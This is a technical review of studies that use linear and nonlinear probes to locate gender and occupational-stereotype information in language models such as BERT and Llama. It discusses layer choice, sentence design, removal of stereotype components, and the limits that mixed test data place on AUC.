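In principle, a nonlinear probe should find gender information in the same layer as a linear probe or in an earlier one. Suppose hidden states have two entries, and an occupation is "female" if both have the same sign and "male" if their signs differ. A linear probe can label at most three of the four sign combinations correctly, whereas a small neural network can learn all four. If the next layer multiplies the two entries and stores the result in a third, a linear probe can label every occupation too. The linear probe's accuracy would then jump at a layer where the nonlinear probe's accuracy had already peaked. This assumes plenty of training data, because with little data the nonlinear probe may overfit and do worse in every layer.

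Two recent studies used nonlinear probes, and neither found its highest scores in particularly early layers. In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained them as part of a method for reducing bias in chat models. For each of nine attributes, including gender, religion and age, they had ChatGPT list up to 100 stereotyped concepts and write ten sentences about each concept, all ending with the name of a social group. They then cut off the name, leaving prompts such as "The violence was carried out by a".

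The team ran these 1,000 prompts per attribute through the model. They recorded the output of each layer's feed-forward network at the last token. For labels, they used the probabilities that the model gave to the different groups as the next word. For each layer, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on 800 examples and measured its F1 score on the other 200.

In Llama-2-Chat 7B, which has 32 layers, the scores tended to rise with depth and usually dropped in the last two layers. For physical appearance, the nine best layers were all between 19 and 30 and had an average F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for all layers. For race, which has more groups and less balanced labels, the average over all layers was only 0.39. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model encodes stereotypes mainly in its middle and deeper layers.

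The labels alone could produce much of this pattern. A model calculates next-word probabilities from its last hidden state, so late layers affect them more directly than early ones. A probe that predicts the model's output should therefore tend to improve with depth, whatever the output is about. The probes may also have scored higher by memorising concepts, because the paper doesn't mention keeping the ten sentences about each concept together when splitting the data.

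Xiao and colleagues then adjusted the feed-forward outputs of the nine best-scoring layers in small steps while the model processed a question, until the probes predicted nearly equal probabilities for all groups. On BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, this reduced the size of the bias scores by about 84% for questions with enough information to answer and 80% for questions without it. Gender bias was small to begin with. On a scale from −100% to 100%, the gender scores went from 1.89% to −0.25% and from 0.78% to −0.19%. The experiment is good evidence that the probes found something the model uses, at least for attributes with larger biases. It is weaker evidence about which layers matter, because the intervention changed nine layers at once.

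In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) studied whether step-by-step reasoning reduces gender bias. They gave five models multiple-choice questions with a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped answer and an option such as "Cannot be determined". They then trained two-layer networks to predict which type of answer the model had chosen. To save computing time, they probed only four layers per model: two where attention differed most between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words, one where it differed little, and one chosen at random.

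Their main score is fidelity, the percentage of test questions for which the probe's prediction matches the model's answer. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B without step-by-step reasoning.

| Dataset | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 79.9 | 92.5 | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 39.0 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 85.4 |
| SocioEconomicQA | 71.7 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
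| StereoSet | 41.0 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 |

Fidelity is clearly lower in layer 4, but the other three layers are hard to rank. The CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet test sets have only about 40 questions each, so the differences between those layers amount to one or two questions. For Llama-8B on StereoSet, the reported figures are identical in all four layers.

Pearman and colleagues infer that information about bias is present throughout the network, including in layers whose attention shows little bias. However, they append the model's answer, for example "1", to the question and probe the hidden state of that token. They shuffle the options, so the digit alone does not reveal whether the answer is stereotyped, but the probe can classify the answer once attention has brought in the text of option 1. Low fidelity in early layers and high fidelity afterwards may therefore show only when the hidden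 state of the digit starts to include the option it stands for. The fifth-layer result has the same weakness.

Unbalanced labels can also make a probe's fidelity misleading. Qwen-32B chose the "unknown" option for more than 99% of the BBQ questions, so probes could reach 99.8% fidelity by nearly always predicting "unknown", even though their average F1 across answer types was only about 0.5. The researchers therefore excluded this model's BBQ and SocioEconomicQA results from their analysis.

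### Several scores for the same hidden states

To isolate the effect of a classifier, a study must keep the model, texts, labels and hidden states the same. *SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), an early study of gender, came close to doing this. It trained two-layer networks with early stopping on each layer of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, and also calculated description length from the same vectors. Each vector was an average over all the words of a text, and the label was the gender of the text's author. The texts were product reviews and posts from Facebook, Reddit and the fitness site Fitocracy.

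Author gender was often hard to predict. In the last layer of RoBERTa-large, F1 was about 81% for posts by public figures but only 57% for posts by members of the US Congress. Higher layers tended to do better, although in the base version of DeBERTa v3 lower layers often did better. The differences between layers were small compared with the variation over five runs. The layers differed much more on a comparison task, which tested whether sentences are grammatical. Lauscher and colleagues conclude that models store information about authors' gender and age in a less concentrated way.

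In the study's comparison of whole models, F1 and description length gave consistent results. The discussion of individual layers relies on F1, so it provides less evidence that the two scores also agree about layers. Both scores are for the same type of classifier, and the study has no linear probe.

Lauscher and colleagues examined copies of RoBERTa-large that others had further trained for tasks such as sentiment analysis and question answering. Information about authors tended to decline in the last five to ten layers, which matches Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's results on further training. The two studies used different labels, texts and scores, so the finding that further training can overwrite gender information in a network's last layers does not depend on a particular classifier.

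In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) made the comparison that *SocioProbe* lacks. They trained both a linear classifier and a network with one hidden layer to recognise gender, ethnicity and other identities from the same vectors. They covered 11 model families and eight datasets, and scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows what share of a classifier's positive predictions are right as it finds more of the positive examples.

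The linear classifier was slightly better on average, by a statistically significant 0.079 standard deviations. On *Bias in Bios*, there was no difference for any model family because the linear classifier already scored at least 0.97 out of 1 everywhere, which makes the task too easy to show whether curved boundaries help.

Which classifier did better also depended on the model and dataset. The linear classifier did better on BERT and RoBERTa, while the network did better on DeBERTa. The network also did better on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with 10 to 20 times as many training examples as two of the other datasets. This advantage largely persisted when the researchers tested the classifiers on other datasets, so it was probably not just overfitting. When they trained on SBIC, a smaller collection of offensive posts, the network usually did worse. Schröder and colleagues recommend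 linear classifiers as the first choice because most datasets for measuring bias are small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* supports this advice. It found that kernel and neural-network probes did worse than linear ones at the sample sizes typical of a bias audit.

Schröder and colleagues used only the last hidden state, so their results don't show whether the two classifiers would point to the same layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* compares them at every layer, but only on word identity and grammatical endings.

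### What explains the disagreement?

The table sets these studies beside the fifth-layer experiment.

| Study | Model | Label | Input to the classifier | Classifier | Score | Where the score is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarrabelly and colleagues | BERT | Occupation label | Hidden state of the pronoun | Linear, early stopping | Accuracy | Fifth layer, in their reading |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | BERT, RoBERTa, JINA | Stated gender | Token or average not specified | Type not specified | Compression | Last layer |
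| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-2-Chat 7B | Model's own probabilities for social groups | Feed-forward output at the last token | Two-layer network | F1 | Middle and late layers |
| Pearman and colleagues | Five models | Type of answer the model chose | Hidden state of the answer | Two-layer network | Fidelity | Most probed layers, except the earliest |
| Lauscher and colleagues | RoBERTa, DeBERTa | Author's gender | Average over the text | Two-layer network, early stopping | F1, description length | Often higher layers, with exceptions |
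| Schröder and colleagues | 11 families | Gender and other identities | Average over the text | Linear and two-layer network | Area under the precision–recall curve | Last layer only |

No two rows differ only in the classifier, so the difference between two results does not isolate the classifier's effect. But some of the other differences between rows have predictable effects.

The labels probably matter most in determining which layers score highest. Detecting a pronoun is enough to predict stated gender but not an occupation label. Probes score higher in layers near the output when the labels come from the model's own output. This could explain why Xiao and colleagues found high scores late in the network with nonlinear probes, which should, if anything, find information earlier than linear ones.

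The choice of vector can change the shape of the whole curve. Suppose a biography has 60 tokens, three of which are "she". The vector for "she" then has a weight of 5% in the average of the initial vectors, and a linear probe with enough data can detect it before the first layer. The curve for stated gender can therefore start near its maximum, whereas in the fifth-layer experiment the curve should start at chance.

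Feed-forward outputs also differ from hidden states in that they contain only what one part of a layer contributes. A hidden state is a running total, so information that one layer adds can remain there in later layers. If layer 20 adds gender information and layer 21 adds none, a probe on hidden states can succeed at both layers, while a probe on feed-forward outputs may succeed only at layer 20. The drop that Xiao and colleagues found in the last two layers could therefore occur even if the hidden states still contain all the information.

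The same layer number also falls at different depths in different models. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a linear probe for the gender of names peaks at layer 5 of Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers. Layer 5 is 18% of the way through that model, compared with 42% of the way through BERT.

The choice of classifier probably matters most where layers are nearly tied. The ranking of ELMo's upper layers by accuracy changed from one random seed to the next, and the online and variational codes disagreed only where the differences were small. A different classifier could plausibly move a slight peak from BERT's fifth layer to its sixth, but it seems less likely to move a clear peak from the fifth layer to the last, unless the original probe's training stopped long before it could use the information in later layers.

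A direct test on BERT would take little compute. A researcher could take the pronouns' hidden states from Winogender, use the same occupation-held-out splits throughout, and compare an early-stopped linear probe, a fully trained one with a weight penalty, a two-layer network and the online code. With ten splits and 12 layers, each of the three probes would need only 120 small training runs. If the methods chose the same layer, their results would still not be independent, because all of them would use the same 60 occupations, and a layer that happens to suit those occupations would score well with every method. Repeating the comparison with a second set of occupations would show whether the agreement extends beyond the first set.

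## Does the probe read a stereotype or a stated gender?

In ordinary text, most nurses are called "she" and most engineers "he", so a probe can often predict an occupation label from a stated gender, or the reverse. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 of them with "she", and 100 about engineers, 90 of them with "he". A probe that detects only the pronoun will give the right occupation label for 180 of the 200 sentences, and a probe that recognises only the occupation will give the right stated gender for the same 180. Both score 90%, but neither score shows whether the model links nurses with women. The 20 sentences about male nurses and female engineers are more informative, because the pronoun detector gets every occupation label in them wrong.

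The training data can cause the same problem. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticise an earlier set of probes that were trained to detect a chatbot user's gender. A language model had written the training conversations for imagined users, and it conveyed their gender mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on such conversations may learn to detect stereotyped interests, even though it is trained on labels for the user's gender.

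One remedy is to delete the gender words. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether the main character of a story is female or male, then repeats the test after deleting the character's name and a list of direct gender terms. The test on the full texts checks that the probe works when the cues are present. However, a list can miss terms such as "pregnant", and the remaining signal may come from the plot instead of the occupation. Other researchers have left the gender words in and controlled which sentences contain them.

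### Training on stated gender, testing on occupations

A probe trained only on stated gender has no occupation labels to memorise. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained such probes on four open models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B.

The training set had 2,500 synthetic prompts in which a user states a gender, a race and a social class, with all combinations equally common. Each prompt also mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that the probe learns to separate the user from other people. The researchers fitted a weight-penalized logistic probe to the last token's hidden state at every layer and kept the layer with the best cross-validated AUC.

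For each of 50 occupations, they wrote 25 prompts in which a user mentions the job but no gender. They compared the probe's output with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical. The last column of the table shows how often the probe put two occupations in the same order as a survey in which 398 Americans rated items, including 11 occupations, by gender. It counts only pairs that the respondents clearly distinguished.

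| Model | Layer used | AUC on stated attributes | Correlation with share of women | Pairs in survey order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 20 of 40 | 0.995 | 0.785 | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 of 40 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13 (of 24 or 28; the paper gives both) | 0.990 | 0.823 | 85.1% |
| OLMo2-1B | 13 of 16 | 0.921 | – | 68.1% |

OLMo's training text is public, so the paper compares the probe with that text instead. GPT-5 labelled the gender of people in up to a thousand snippets per occupation, and the percentage of women in each occupation correlated at 0.795 with the probe's output. These percentages reflect what the model learned from more closely than labour statistics do.

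These correlations are good evidence that the models link occupations with gender. The researchers chose the layers by how well probes predicted stated attributes, so a lucky choice of layer could not have inflated the correlations much. With 50 occupations, a correlation of 0.785 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.87. Qwen's correlation falls within that interval, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The survey percentages are consistent with 47 pairs, of which OLMo's probe ordered 32 correctly.

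A high correlation also doesn't show where the probe's boundary between "female" and "male" lies. The correlation could be perfect even if the probe classified all 50 occupations as male, with nurses closest to the boundary and carpenters furthest away. Some test prompts also contain more than a job title. In one, the user works as a nanny, "preparing healthy meals and snacks for the children", so the mentions of cooking and children may contribute to the score.

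The main assumption is that the direction separating "I'm a woman" from "I'm a man" still represents gender when a user mentions only a job. It might also respond to other differences between occupations, such as caring for people versus working with machines. Adding the direction to the hidden states changed the model's guess at a user's first name, which suggests that the direction is related to gender. One could further test this by training probes on the same prompts with shuffled gender labels and checking whether their outputs also correlate with the share of women.

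The table lists the layers where stated gender was easiest to predict, but the association with occupations might be strongest in other layers. Even for stated gender, the best layer may be little better than others. When Neplenbroek and colleagues trained similar probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy reached 100% before the second half of the layers.

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) used an older version of this design in *The Birth of Bias*. They trained an LSTM on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia and studied its input vectors, which the rest of the sentence, including any pronoun, cannot affect. They fitted a maximum-margin classifier to unambiguously gendered words and projected 54 occupation words onto its direction. The projections correlated at only about 0.4 with US labour statistics, perhaps because the text itself matched those statistics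 poorly. An occupation's tendency to occur near male rather than female words in the text correlated with the same statistics at just 0.33.

### Putting the occupation and the stated gender in conflict

In a sentence such as "The woman is a plumber", the stated gender conflicts with the occupation's stereotype. If the probe classifies the hidden state of "plumber" as female, that state reflects the stated gender, whereas if the probe classifies it as male, the stereotype appears to be stronger.

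Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, ran this test in Dutch. They trained a 12-layer BERT from scratch on 508 books (about 26 million words) and saved checkpoints during training. At each checkpoint, they fitted a soft-margin linear support vector machine to the last hidden states of almost 10,000 occurrences of gendered words such as "king" and "mother". They kept all occurrences of each word together, in either the training or the test data.

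The classifier's accuracy on the Dutch BERT started at about 50%, exceeded 68% by the end of the second pass through the books, and levelled off just above 92% at about the twentieth. Van der Wal and colleagues' LSTM had reached about 93% after three passes. The LSTM concentrated gender information in one entry of its vectors, which alone gave about 90% accuracy. In the Dutch BERT, the best single entry gave 77%, and removing it barely affected the classifier.

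Klein and colleagues then built 5,148 sentences of the form "The woman is a plumber" and applied the classifier to the profession word. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the subject's gender. Accuracy was 82.5% when that gender was the majority in the profession, according to Dutch labour statistics, and 43.7% when it was not.

These averages mix two kinds of Dutch profession words. Many professions have an unmarked form, such as *directeur*, and a form with a female suffix, such as *directrice*. For women in mostly male professions, accuracy was 83% with the suffix and only 9% without it. For women in mostly female professions, accuracy was 97% with the suffix and 60% without it.

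Converting these accuracies into the percentage of sentences that the classifier labelled "male" makes the role of the subject clearer. The table covers only unmarked forms.

| Profession | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Held mostly by men | 93% | 91% |
| Held mostly by women | 40% | 40% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference, while changing the type of profession made a difference of about 50 points. So along this direction, the hidden state of an unmarked profession word contained information about the profession and almost none about the stated gender.

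The boundary's position is less certain. Klein and colleagues define the gender score as the weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and use its sign as the prediction. This omits the classifier's constant b. Even with b, a boundary fitted to words like "king" and "mother" in novels may not be neutral for professions in short template sentences. A misplaced boundary could produce many "male" predictions and hide an effect of the subject where nearly all predictions are already "male". A misplaced boundary would explain the equal figures in the second row less well, since 40% leaves room for change in both directions.

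Stated gender might also be present in a direction that the classifier did not use. Zhao and colleagues could predict it from occupation vectors in ELMo, but they had trained their classifier on those vectors to do so. A Dutch BERT with so little training text may also be worse at using context than larger models. The study covers only the last layer, so it cannot show whether stated gender reached the profession word in an earlier layer and then faded.

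Neplenbroek and colleagues ran a similar experiment in English with chat models, but the stereotypes they tested concern hobbies, food, drinks and character traits, not occupations. For example, a simulated user introduces himself as a man and then asks for advice about interests associated with women. The researchers trained linear probes on the introductions alone and applied them after up to six further rounds of conversation. They read the hidden states after adding the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is".

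The probes for Llama 3.1 8B still identified the stated group more than 90% of the time at the end of conversations on neutral topics, but they assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases when the topics carried conflicting stereotypes. Without the neutral conversations as a control, the errors could mean that the model loses information from the introduction. The probes' predictions still matched the stated gender in most of Llama's conversations, unlike in the Dutch sentences. One reason may be that the added sentence is a prompt for the user's gender, so the model has to gather that information at the token where the probe is applied.

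### What carries over from Dutch to English

The gap between 83% and 9% has no direct English equivalent, because English uses the same word, such as "director" or "nurse", for men and women. The closest cases are pairs such as "actor" and "actress", where the female form refers to a woman by definition.

Dutch grammar may also explain part of the preference for "male". Profession words without a feminine suffix were historically male and are now generic, but writers still use the suffixed forms for some women. If a book calls female nurses *verpleegster*, its remaining uses of *verpleger* will refer to men more often than men's share of the workforce would suggest. A model could then learn that *verpleger* is male without learning a stereotype about nursing. In English, "nurse" refers to both women and men, so the same mechanism cannot apply.

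The suffixes could help the classifier. Its training words included *koningin* (queen) and *prinses* (princess), and some female profession words have the same endings, such as *kunstenares* (female artist). The tokenizer often splits words into pieces, and the researchers averaged the hidden states of these pieces, so the classifier may have learned to recognise an ending. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their single direction can mix grammatical marking with stereotypes. They suggest testing invented professions, such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, which differ in ending but have no stereotype.

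Female forms are more common and more accepted in Flanders than in the Netherlands, so a model trained on different Dutch texts might give different results. The comparison of unmarked forms is the part most relevant to English, and a researcher could repeat it in English with few changes.

### Fitting separate components

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022), Limisiewicz and Mareček tried to separate stereotypical from factual gender information in English models. Their "factual gender" covers both stated gender and words that are gendered by definition. They studied two sizes of BERT and a smaller related model, ELECTRA.

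They began by measuring each model's own stereotypes instead of using labour statistics. For a sentence with a masked pronoun, they calculated how much revealing an occupation changes the model's preference for "he" over "she":

b = log[P(he)/P(she)] with the occupation visible − log[P(he)/P(she)] with the occupation masked

If the model gives "he" 40% and "she" 20% before the word "nurse" is visible, and "he" 10% and "she" 40% afterwards, b is log 0.25 − log 2, or about −2.1. The average b across the three models was −1.84 for "nurse" and 0.87 for "carpenter". Measuring b matters because a model's leaning can differ from a word's label in a published list. Zhao and colleagues' list treats "salesperson" as male, but both BERT models leaned towards "she".

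The researchers kept the two signals apart by never showing the model both the occupation and the pronoun. For the stereotype task, they revealed the occupation, masked the pronoun and used the pronoun's hidden state to predict b. For the factual task, they revealed the pronoun, masked the occupation and used the occupation's hidden state to predict f, which is −1 for "she", 1 for "he" and 0 for "they". In both cases, they subtracted the hidden state obtained from the same sentence with both words masked, to remove the influence of the remaining words.

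Their orthogonal probe first rotates this difference, which changes the coordinates but loses no information. It then multiplies each new coordinate by a weight:

prediction = ‖s ⊙ O(h − h₀) − c‖_d

Here h and h₀ are the hidden states with and without the revealed word, O is the rotation, s contains the weights, c is a constant vector and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The last step subtracts the length of the negative entries from the length of the positive ones, so the vector (3, 4, −1) gives 5 − 1 = 4. Both tasks share the rotation but have their own s and c. Training tends to push most weights to zero, and the coordinates with non-zero weights for b form the stereotype component. This component had 18 to 80 coordinates, depending on the model, and shared some of them with the factual component.

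On BERT, this probe has 592,896 parameters, compared with 769 for an ordinary linear probe, so it could easily memorise the 62 nouns in its training data. Limisiewicz and Mareček therefore tested it on 21 other nouns. In the last layer, its predictions of b correlated with the true values at 0.876 for the smaller BERT, 0.946 for the larger BERT and 0.451 for ELECTRA.

Like Xiao and colleagues' labels, b comes from the model's own output, so the last layer has an advantage in any comparison between layers. This makes the high figures for BERT less surprising.

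### What happened when they removed the stereotype component

Limisiewicz and Mareček removed the component by replacing its coordinates with constants. They also tried a milder version that kept any coordinate with a larger weight for factual gender than for the stereotype. The table shows the average b² after changing only the last layer. A lower value means less stereotyping for 104 gender-neutral nouns, mostly occupations, while a high value is appropriate for 26 gendered words, such as "queen".

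| Model | Coordinates removed | Gender-neutral nouns | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | None | 0.504 | 6.177 |
| | All stereotype coordinates | 0.136 | 2.914 |
| | Milder version | 0.184 | 3.780 |
| Larger BERT | None | 0.099 | 1.363 |
| | All stereotype coordinates | 0.051 | 0.701 |
| | Milder version | 0.057 | 1.156 |
| ELECTRA | None | 0.367 | 1.360 |
| | All stereotype coordinates | 0.124 | 0.100 |
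| | Milder version | 0.186 | 0.901 |

Removing all stereotype coordinates reduced stereotyping in every model, but it also removed much of the appropriate gender information. In the larger BERT, the values for neutral nouns and gendered words both fell by about half. In ELECTRA, the value fell by 66% for neutral nouns and 93% for gendered words. The milder version reduced stereotyping almost as much and preserved much more of the difference between words like "king" and "queen".

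In a separate test, the models filled in a masked pronoun for a person who is usually named in the text. The full removal lowered ELECTRA's accuracy from 62.4% to 28.0% for female pronouns but raised it from 68.0% to 73.1% for male ones. The supposed stereotype component therefore contained information that the model needed to predict "she" correctly. The milder version of the removal slightly raised accuracy for both genders.

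Later work on larger models also found that the two signals overlap. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) tried to erase the stereotype from 12 layers of Llama 2 13B while protecting factual gender. They removed about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype (how strongly the hidden vectors vary with it), but also lost 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. The factual signal was strong in a few directions, while the stereotype signal was spread weakly over several hundred.

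Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, had more success with SPLICE, a method that keeps the factual covariance exactly the same. It can do this as long as the stereotype and factual signals do not share a direction after the hidden states are whitened. The authors gave each profession word a stereotype score and a factual score. "Plumber", for example, has a high stereotype score, and "waiter" has a high factual score. They then estimated how much each score affects the model's odds of "he" over "she".

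In Llama 2 7B, one additional point on the stereotype score multiplied these odds by 3.59 before the change and by 0.79 afterwards, so the effect slightly reversed. The multiplier for the factual score rose from 15.71 to 24.27. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell from 19.02 to 13.43, while a standard erasure method lowered it further, to 7.68. Preserving the covariance therefore did not keep the model's behaviour constant. These results are for the last layer, and Holstege and colleagues report that the covariance-preserving method sometimes fails in middle layers.

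### Choosing a design for a claim about stereotypes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's design best supports the basic claim that a model associates occupations with a gender. The probe is never trained on occupation labels, and the test sentences state no gender, so a high correlation can't come from memorised labels or from a pronoun in the sentence.

It is debatable whether such an association should be called a stereotype. If a user mentions only that they are a nurse, "probably a woman" is an accurate guess, since most US nurses are women. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a model should stay neutral unless the user states a gender, but others may accept a well-calibrated guess. Conflicting sentences largely avoid this dispute, because a guess based on occupation should not outweigh a direct statement. They are therefore the better test of a harmful stereotype, provided the study includes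 neutral cases to show that the model can retain the stated gender at all.

Limisiewicz and Mareček's approach is more useful for testing whether one can remove a stereotype without erasing other gender information. The component adds little evidence that a stereotype exists, because b already measures the model's preference directly. The split also depends on which nouns and sentences the researcher uses to define each signal, and it assigns any coordinate that serves both signals to only one of them.

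For the fifth layer of BERT, the first two designs could be combined. A researcher could train a probe at each layer on gendered words in sentences without occupations. The test sentences would pair every occupation with "the man", "the woman" and "the person", and the probe's score for the occupation word could then be modelled as

score = a + β₁ × (share of women in the occupation) + β₂ × (stated gender)

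where stated gender is 1 for "the woman", −1 for "the man" and 0 for "the person". Standardising the scores within each layer would make the coefficients comparable. If β₁ rose at the fifth layer, that would support Yarrabelly and colleagues' conclusion. If only β₂ rose, the layer would be where the subject's gender reaches the occupation word, which has nothing to do with stereotypes.

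## How does the choice of test sentences move the score?

The same probe on the same model can score anywhere from chance to perfect, depending on how many of the test sentences contain a gender word. Mo Hai and Haifeng Li measured this in six models in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*. The AUC for gender was 1.000 in all six when every sentence contained a word such as "man" or "woman", but between 0.67 and 0.72 when only 30% of the sentences did. The models were the same in both tests, so the lower scores don't show that they are less biased.

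### The sentences and the probe

The six models are BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hai and Li tested them for gender, race, religion and age.

They built their sentences from 340 contexts. Of these, 220 combine 44 professions with five sentence frames, such as "The … works as a carpenter" and "As a carpenter, the … is highly respected". The other 120 describe traits and activities. They filled the gap in each context with both words from one of eight gendered pairs, such as man/woman, father/mother or husband/wife, which gave 680 sentences, half labelled "male" and half "female". They then filled the same gaps with "person" and "individual" to get 680 neutral sentences, and labelled these at random.

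The probe is a logistic regression with a weight penalty. Its input is the average of all the tokens' hidden states in the middle layer, after standardising. Hai and Li divided the data into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this with five random seeds. Sentences with the same context, including both members of a pair, stayed in the same part.

A probe can score below chance when paired sentences are split between the training and test data, because a test sentence about a man then has a near-copy about a woman in the training data, with the opposite label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this effect for labels other than gender. A probe's accuracy at one layer was 24.4% with a random split and 56% when pairs stayed together.

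However, the training and test data contain the same eight word pairs, so the probe only has to recognise sixteen words to score 1.000 on marked sentences.

### The best score a mixture allows

AUC is based on comparing a random "female" example with a random "male" one. Suppose 30% of the sentences are marked and the probe separates "man" from "woman" perfectly. The result of each comparison then depends on whether neither, one, or both of the sentences are marked.

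| Marked sentences in the comparison | Share of comparisons | Chance of the right order | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | 1 | 0.090 |
| One | 0.42 | 1 | 0.420 |
| Neither | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.755 |

The probe can beat chance on a pair of sentences when only one is marked for gender, because a neutral sentence scores between the male and female ones. If neither is marked, both labels are random and the probe performs at chance.

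Hai and Li derive a general formula for a share α of marked sentences:

AUC_max(α) = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here, s is the distance between the average "male" and "female" hidden states relative to the spread within each class, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula assumes that neutral sentences lie halfway between the two classes, so the middle term uses half the distance. It also assumes that all three groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

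If the classes are far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1 and the formula becomes

AUC_max(α) ≈ 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

For α = 0.3, this is 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.7/2 = 0.755, as in the table. The approximation is accurate to within 0.005 when s is at least 6.6, and s was above 6.6 for every model on the template sentences.

| Model | Separation s for gender | AUC, all sentences marked | AUC, 30% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
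| GPT-2 Small | 10.4 | 1.000 | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 14.2 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.4 | 1.000 | 0.691 |
| GPT-2 XL | 18.7 | 1.000 | 0.715 |
| BERT | 13.3 | 1.000 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.3 | 1.000 | 0.686 |

Hai and Li also tested nine values of α for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. The formula's average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst, which was gender in BERT. They fitted nothing to these curves, but the test is less demanding than that suggests, because the separations are so large that the predicted curve is almost the same for every model. The experiment mainly confirms what happens when one mixes easy examples with examples on which the probe can only guess.

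For gender, the neutral sentences lay near the midpoint, as assumed. They were at most 2.7 from it, in the units of s, and well short of either class. For religion in two GPT-2 models, the neutral sentences lay beyond the average of one class, but the formula's errors in those cases were no larger than usual.

Hai and Li describe a share of 30% as realistic, but the share varies between texts. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) reports that 15 million of 100 million Wikipedia sentences contained pronouns of exactly one gender. A share of 15% would limit the AUC to about 0.64. Counting names and words such as "actress" would raise both the share and the limit somewhat.

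A researcher who only wants to know whether a model represents stated gender can avoid the problem by leaving out the neutral sentences. This isn't possible if the label describes something most sentences don't mention, such as the gender of a text's author.

### Why probes fall short of the limit

The measured scores for gender are 0.04 to 0.08 below the limit of 0.755. Only 90 of the 300 sentences are marked, and the other 210 have random labels. With so few sentences, the probe could fit every label, and its AUC on the training data was close to 1. It therefore memorised the random labels, which made its boundary less suitable for new sentences.

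Doubling the number of sentences typically narrowed the gap between training and test AUC by only about 6%, based on the log-log slopes that Hai and Li report. With a stronger weight penalty, each doubling narrowed the gap by 18% to 23%. Comparisons of models in this setting therefore also depend on the strength of the penalty.

The sentence contexts also affect the score. Hai and Li resampled the training data so that gender labels were correlated with whether a sentence was about a profession or a trait. On balanced test data, the AUC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. The size of the effect is uncertain because they used only one random sample at each correlation level, and the score appeared to improve at a correlation of 0.2.

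Templates also exaggerate the separation between classes. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase their sentences and kept 208 pairs that still contained the marker words. The AUC for gender stayed between 0.984 and 0.996 in the three models they tested, but s fell from 10.4 to 5.3 in GPT-2 Small, from 16.4 to 9.3 in GPT-2 Large and from 8.3 to 2.8 in Qwen. Some of the drop may come from the smaller sample. Hai and Li recommend ranking models by s, since AUC can't distinguish models that all score 1.000, but the ranking is meaningful only if every model receives the same sentences.

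*Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* found that templates that state a person's group can also systematically distort measurements of bias in model outputs. In that paper, "probe" means a test prompt, not a classifier. Hai and Li list their reliance on templates as a limitation. They also tested only English and reduced each attribute to one contrast, such as Christian versus Muslim for religion.

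### When a chance-level score means too little data

If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, its AUC on a separate test set has a standard error of

σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of "male" and "female" examples. For 150 of each, this is 0.033. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires an AUC above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.033 ≈ 0.555. According to the formula for well-separated classes, the best possible AUC reaches this value when 5.6% of the sentences are marked, or about 17 out of 300. This is the basis for Hai and Li's rule that detection at 300 sentences requires a share of about 5% to 6%.

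The rule is optimistic because even an ideal probe would pass the test only half the time at exactly that share. Cross-validation also makes the AUC vary by more than σ₀, because the probes for different folds share training examples. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on noise and found standard errors 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀. If they had treated the five random seeds as independent experiments, they would have reported a signal in 22% to 32% of these runs instead of 5%.

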